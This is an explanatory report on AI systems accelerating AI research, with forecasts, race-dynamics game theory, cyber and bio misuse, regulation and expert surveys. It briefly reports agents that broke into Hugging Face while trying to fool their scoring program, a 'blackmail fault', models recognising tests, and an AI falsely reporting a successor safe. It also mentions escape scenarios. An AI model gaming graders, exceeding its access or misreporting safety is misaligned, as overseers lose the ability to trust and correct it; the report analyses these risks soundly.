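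OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported how often agents succeeded at tasks. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the rise may come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

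Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). High-level planning was still a very small part of what agents produced in August. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgement.

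The same researchers sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people. They said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights about pretraining for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is probably the clearest public example of an AI system helping to build a better one, because Codex contributed ideas as well as labour.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. It also polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure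 to be somewhat lower.

Staff estimates deserve even more suspicion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

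Anthropic's tests are more informative than its polls. With each new model, the company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

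In another test, Anthropic had Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

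These tasks have a measurable score to improve. Choosing a research direction is harder to test. Anthropic tried to do so using 129 real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, so 64% does not mean that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. The rise within five months is better evidence of progress, but it still depends on Claude's grading of Claude's proposals.

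In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing such measurements regularly. By the company's index, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the ratings come partly from Claude.

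### Has AI made AI progress faster?

A company could automate a quarter of its research without building better models any sooner, so METR looked at whether the models themselves were improving faster. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

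*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a larger role in late 2025. That qualification fits nostalgebraist's view that Anthropic got a one-off boost from a new training method around then.

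The estimate of "twice as fast" is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The scores also cover mostly well-defined tasks. The figure of 80% is METR's judgement, based mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, rather than the result of an experiment in which some teams worked without AI. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, but accepting that AI caused most of the speedup largely requires trusting METR.

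### Forecasts of full automation

METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts sharply forward five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit had written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and escapes human control. Its forecasters now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only even odds of reaching that point before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

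They worked out that METR's figures imply a pace 1.7 times the historical one because of AI alone. (METR's central estimate is a gain of 0.9 over the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7.) They then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
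| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that each further point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can feed the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

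The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic's own staff supplied. The earliest date, February 2027, is also the least reliable. Before the METR report, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November 2026, so the date comes from a small fraction of the runs of a model that had just failed an important test. When the group also required the runs to include a more modest speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis highly preliminary and could not determine why the model had been wrong.

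Their record so far is mixed. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed their forecasts. The large jump came less than three months later. They deserve credit for publishing their misses and changing their minds, but forecasts that one partly redacted report can move this far could easily move again. The group also argues for a pause in the same post.

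### What could hold the loop back

The most practical objection is that speeding up one part of a job soon makes the other parts the problem. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a researcher spends half their time coding, and coding becomes eight times as fast, their work overall becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, their work would be only twice as fast.

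Human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The problem is not limited to AI companies. In October, Ars Technica reported on a study of coding agents that found human review "absorbed" the gains, so more code did not lead to more finished software (cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026).

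The reply is that p, the share of the work AI does, can increase. If AI takes over 90% of the work, the ceiling on the speedup rises from twofold to tenfold, and at 99% it rises to a hundredfold. AI can also do review, and Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but would have left most of them for someone else to find.

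Limits on computing power are harder to get around. Testing an idea about training means training a model, and a company has only so many chips. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons in August, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers quickly moved other work onto the chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. Some experiments also take weeks, no matter how clever the person or program that designed them.

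In the simple model, a shortage of chips can stop the loop from accelerating. Suppose that doubling software quality speeds up research by a factor of only 2^a, where a is less than 1 because experiments have to wait for chips. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before, so the loop accelerates only if a is greater than 1/r. At the middle estimate of r, 1.2, a must exceed 0.83. If a fairly ordinary shortage of chips lowers a to 0.5, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last, and progress slows. With r = 3, the same shortage would not stop the acceleration.

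Better software partly relieves the shortage by letting each experiment use less computing time. For example, the same chips could run many more small experiments with the training code that Claude made 52 times as fast. AI researchers may also waste fewer runs by choosing better experiments or catching bugs early, and companies keep buying chips. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so developers still have to test them at full scale, which keeps growing.

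The remaining objections are that the judgement to pick the right problem may resist automation for a long time, and that the field may run low on improvements. Anthropic answers the first by arguing that AI rarely advances through flashes of genius. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. This is persuasive about the next year or two but less so about a long run of doublings, because a field that advances through many small fixes can also use up the good ones. Anthropic allows that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, but thinks this unlikely because none has bent yet. That is not strong evidence, because an S-curve looks much like an exponential before it bends.

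METR also looked for these obstacles and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. He takes the report as a sign that time is running out, but concedes that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear. The objections make an explosion within weeks look unlikely, but they are much weaker against the possibility of progress at two or three times the old pace for a year or more.

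### Why an uncertain loop is still frightening

If the pace of AI progress doubles, safety work will fall further behind unless it speeds up too, even if the acceleration later fades. In its May review, METR criticized Anthropic's risk report for missing the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

Amodei's first of two reasons for wanting to slow down is that AI is helping to build AI. He writes that this is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that if nobody checks the process, it could advance beyond people's ability to understand and control the systems. Kaplan goes further, arguing that recursive self-improvement must not go ahead without human oversight, given how uncertain alignment is. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher will also do alignment research, but admits that it does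 not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company published this alongside its progress figures, the same weekend its chief scientist called for a slowdown.

Besides speed, researchers worry that when AI systems write the training code, produce the data and run the tests for the next model, a fault in the current model can affect all three. People also do less of the work that might have helped them notice it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool the program that scored them. An AI system doing research with the same habit could report that its successor was safe because its own graders rewarded that result. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave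 people in an extremely bad position.

Companies could in principle wait until the loop is clearly under way and then slow down. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this, but it has been hard to tell whether its models have crossed it. In its public risk report of August, the company described the help from AI as large but not enough to double the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged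 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It published that judgement in November, nearly four months later, and could not be certain even with access to the company's private data.

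## Competition, misuse and slow institutions

An early-warning threshold helps only if the company that crosses it slows down, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. AI safety researchers doubt that developers will adjust to the speed of capability gains on their own, or that governments will make them do so in time.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two companies each choose to develop AI slowly or fast. In the table, the first number in each cell is what company A gets and the second is what company B gets.

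| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B goes slow, company A gets 4 points by going fast and 3 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by going slow. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to go slow don't solve it, because a company that fully trusts its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own. Enforcement would solve it. If a regulator took 2 points from any company that went fast, each company would do better by going slow, whatever its rival did.

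Now change the payoffs in every case except the one where both go fast.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers to go slow if B does, and goes fast only for fear that B will. This is called a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. If A thinks B will go slow with probability p, going slow is worth 4p on average and going fast is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A goes slow when p is above one half. The companies can cooperate without punishments if each can verify what the other is doing. Keeping the agreement gets harder with more companies, since one racing rival may be enough to spoil it. If four rivals are each independently 80% likely to go slow, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

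Beliefs about danger can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose any fast development in the first table carries a chance of a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. If that chance exceeds 25%, going fast against a slow rival is worth less than 3 on average, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If the disaster costs each company 10 points, a chance of about 7% is enough. People who disagree about whether a slowdown is realistic may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is.

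Someone who thinks the danger is small may see no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 2 points each per round, while two careful players earn 1 each. Over the whole game, careful play is worth 59 points, and cutting corners is worth 68 if nothing goes wrong. Being careful together scores better only if the risk of losing everything is above 13%.

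### Which game are the companies playing?

People inside the companies mostly describe a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter said "intense competitive pressure" made it impossible to slow down alone. By September their bosses were also asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Players stuck in the first table would behave this way, but a company that wanted to carry on would also find it convenient to say it can't stop alone.

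*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, safety improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops and waits, and eventually both advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, and the firms' expectations of each other determine which one occurs.

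In the model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so giving outside evaluators access to those models could make a slowdown both safer and easier to agree on. The firms in the model also care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If most of the harm would fall on other people, a company can be in the situation the first table describes while society as a whole would be much better off with a slowdown.

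There is some evidence that AI companies will follow a rival's example. When Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. On speed, the companies are probably still closer to the situation in the first table, and a voluntary slowdown would need some enforcement.

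### The United States and China

Published models of competition between governments disagree, mainly because they make different assumptions about what governments want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a country values its capability relative to its rival's. Any country that pauses therefore loses security, which creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both cut safety to the minimum. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes the catastrophic risks that a race would add for both sides, and concludes that the situation is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if the other does too.

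*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to show when two countries would race to superintelligence and when they would rather pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, then varies how bad the catastrophe would be, how large a lead one country has and how much the winner gains. When the countries are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. When they fear catastrophe somewhat more, both would rather pause but need to trust each other. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper concedes that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

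Verification also has to detect violations early enough for a country to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six months. In this example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, and it counts against plans such as the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause.

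Which of the two tables fits the United States and China therefore depends on what each government believes about the risk, and on whether inspectors could see enough. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. This order is consistent with the tables, since neither country gives up much by banning a use it doesn't want anyone to pursue.

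### Attackers and defenders

Even if companies agreed on a safe pace for developing their own models, people could still misuse AI to cause harm on purpose. In computer security, speed matters because attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws. Once a flaw is found, an attacker has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, while a defender has to write a fix and get everyone to install it. AI can speed up most of this work, but hospitals and small businesses, among others, still have to install the fix on their computers.

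In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could get a head start on attackers in securing their software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the sceptics were partly right. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). The UK government's AI Security Institute also found an improvement, especially in multi-step simulated attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

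The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the increase may have come from people looking harder. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

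Figures for the rest of the year suggest that AI has made flaws much easier to find, while fixing them remains slow. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has roughly doubled too.

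Large companies seem able to keep up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Others are struggling. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Many maintainers are volunteers, and models that find flaws faster give them more work.

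Any head start is also temporary. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, an ordinary frontier model would have matched it by about November. Models that anyone can download and run are also improving, and no company can withdraw them after release. Restricting a model therefore gives defenders some months to fix weaknesses, and faster capability gains by competitors shorten that time.

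### Biological misuse

Biological risks worry many researchers more than cyber risks, because a software update can't protect people from a biological virus. Amodei, who heads an AI company, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology and that a catastrophe there could be much worse. He predicts that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones.

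The measurements give mixed results. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked models and expert virologists difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% correctly, compared with about 22% for the experts, whose questions were chosen to match their own specialities.

Laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

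The trial is the better guide to what an untrained person could do, and it suggests that practical skill was still a serious barrier in 2025. It is weak reassurance about the present because the participants used models from mid-2025, when the best time horizons were a few hours at most. The trial also did not test how much AI would help someone who already had laboratory training.

### Laws and model releases

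Amodei's essay is mainly about another difference in speed, between AI progress and lawmaking. Congress can take several years to pass a law. If a bill takes two years and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the leading model's time horizon grows about a hundredfold between the first draft and the vote.

Amodei admits that a detailed law passed in 2023 could have missed the most important risks, because nobody knew then exactly how the risks would appear. He says Anthropic had a similar problem with its voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the effort. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei now wants mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous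 releases, and compares this system to the rules for aircraft.

The US government chose a much lighter approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order also set up a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and ruled out any mandatory licence.

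Thirty days is enough to run prepared tests, but probably not enough for the kind of investigation that traced the blackmail fault or found that models recognized when they were being tested. The order's benchmarks cover only hacking. Its access period is tied to a planned release, so it might not cover a research prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The voluntary arrangement changed within two weeks. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, ending public access until Anthropic could restore it on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center often criticizes President Trump, but an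 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The government can act quickly when it wants to, but it has been slow to make public rules. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export law fits AI models at all. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was less frightened of the model than angry with Anthropic, with which it had been feuding for months. Officials finalized the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They later refused to hand over key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an earlier agreement (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).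 Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not even know which models the framework covers. The framework may be working well, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

### Jobs and power

People who lose work to a new technology usually need years to retrain or move, and Amodei worries that AI will advance too quickly for them to do so. He proposes insurance that tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paying job, and incentives for employers to avoid layoffs. He calls lasting, large-scale job loss a "decent possibility".

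He also fears that AI could let a small group in a government or company seize power before courts or voters can react. An army of autonomous drones might carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers may refuse. Secret control over model releases poses a milder risk of the same kind, because officials could give their allies better AI than their opponents get.

### The case against slowing down

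Critics of a slowdown argue that it mostly helps whoever ignores it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the new US limits on releases could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win. Gan's model gives this concern some support. In the model, when the leading country adopts certain safety rules and the follower keeps racing, the leader becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the world's risk rises because the follower can catch up at a stage when the technology is most dangerous. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone for long, but a much weaker one against an agreement that binds both sides or a short delay by a country that is well ahead.

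If AI speeds up the search for new medicines, some patients will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. A pause could also hurt people's savings, since Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. But researchers would still have the existing models, which they have barely begun to use. The regulatory process may also delay new medicines more than a pause would. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through it, and he wants regulators to speed that up even while others slow down frontier AI.

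Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly preserve incumbents' profits. A large company can pay for months of outside testing more easily than a new one, and a freeze on capability would keep the current leaders in front. This concern is especially important when Anthropic or OpenAI proposes the rules. Amodei's plan would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare small developers but not a newcomer trying to catch up.

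Finally, a slowdown would hold back defenders as well as attackers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, effectively told Epoch AI's readers that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

 

Defenders can also use a new model before its public release, as Glasswing showed, and each flaw they fix is permanently closed to attackers. In software, this may well favour defenders in the long run, provided people install the fixes. This argument is less convincing in biology, because a vaccine still needs trials and factories even if a model designs it quickly.

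## How far AI experts agree with the warnings

Most of these arguments concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, so people often look to AI experts to judge how seriously to take them. Experts mostly agree that the dangers deserve attention, but they disagree about as widely as possible on how large the dangers are.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted figures are now three years old and come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. In October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, they invited about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 responded. A random group of 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean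 was 16.2%.

A few high answers can produce a gap like that. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, as in the survey, but without the two highest answers the mean would be 5.5%. Neither figure describes the group well, because hardly anyone in it answered 16% and the median doesn't show that about a quarter gave about 20% or more.

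Other respondents got slightly different questions:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will they do so within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control future advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question describes one way the disaster in the first could happen, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median answer was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but of doing every occupation better and more cheaply only by 2116.

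Only 15% of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and did not reply, and found that people in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The survey therefore under-represents both groups. It does not seem to have attracted mainly people with strong views, since the invitation was vague about the topic, respondents got $50, and only 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little, though they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

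About 70% of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but the group was divided on fast capability gains. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

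### A newer survey, with a lower bar for catastrophe

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next five years if governments and companies carried on as before. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%.

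These numbers measure something different from the 2023 numbers, which look much less alarming. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. A wave of cyberattacks could cause losses above $100 billion without threatening anyone's survival.

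The panel was also likely to be worried, because some experts had nominated themselves and each rated only the risks they specialized in. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, no more than 27% picked any one risk, so even specialists in AI risk do not agree on which danger matters most.

### Tools or agents

Individual estimates range more widely than these averages. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, often called p(doom), at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has put it below 1%. LeCun's co-winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are among the best-known people warning about the danger, so differences in technical skill can't fully explain the disagreement.

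For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds from academics and 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages.

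Field found two patterns in the answers, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views. People with the first view tended to expect future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, and to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Those with the second tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Many people fit neither view neatly. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so some must have agreed with both.

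Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) The term refers to the idea that systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn a system off, compared with 41% of the rest.

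Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but his own experiment barely supports this. Participants read passages that included an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a dramatic essay about the near future. At most, the passages shifted opinion slightly towards concern, and the change was not statistically significant. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that stage, but the correlations are weak too. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It is at least as plausible that people learn the field's terms because they already find the worry convincing.

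### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed alternative to the safety researchers' view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI's effects will arrive in the way those of earlier technologies did, and that AI is not like a new species. "Normal" does not mean minor here, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

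They argue that an invention affects society through a series of steps, each of which takes time. After physicists had worked out electromagnetism, engineers still had to build useful products, and factories had to reorganize before they gained much from electric motors. A better generator does little to speed up those later steps. On this view, time horizons and benchmark scores measure progress at the first step. Effects on jobs and institutions, and most dangers, depend on the later steps, during which people have time to adapt and make rules.

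The argument that slow adoption will limit AI's effects is persuasive about employment but much less so about some of the other dangers. A criminal can use AI to write an exploit before hospitals have reorganized to use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI, so slow adoption elsewhere did not prevent the break-in.

Narayanan and Kapoor plan to publish a book on the subject in 2027, so they have a stake in the idea, but they have also acknowledged its limits. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not "losing sleep over it", and he does not expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work.

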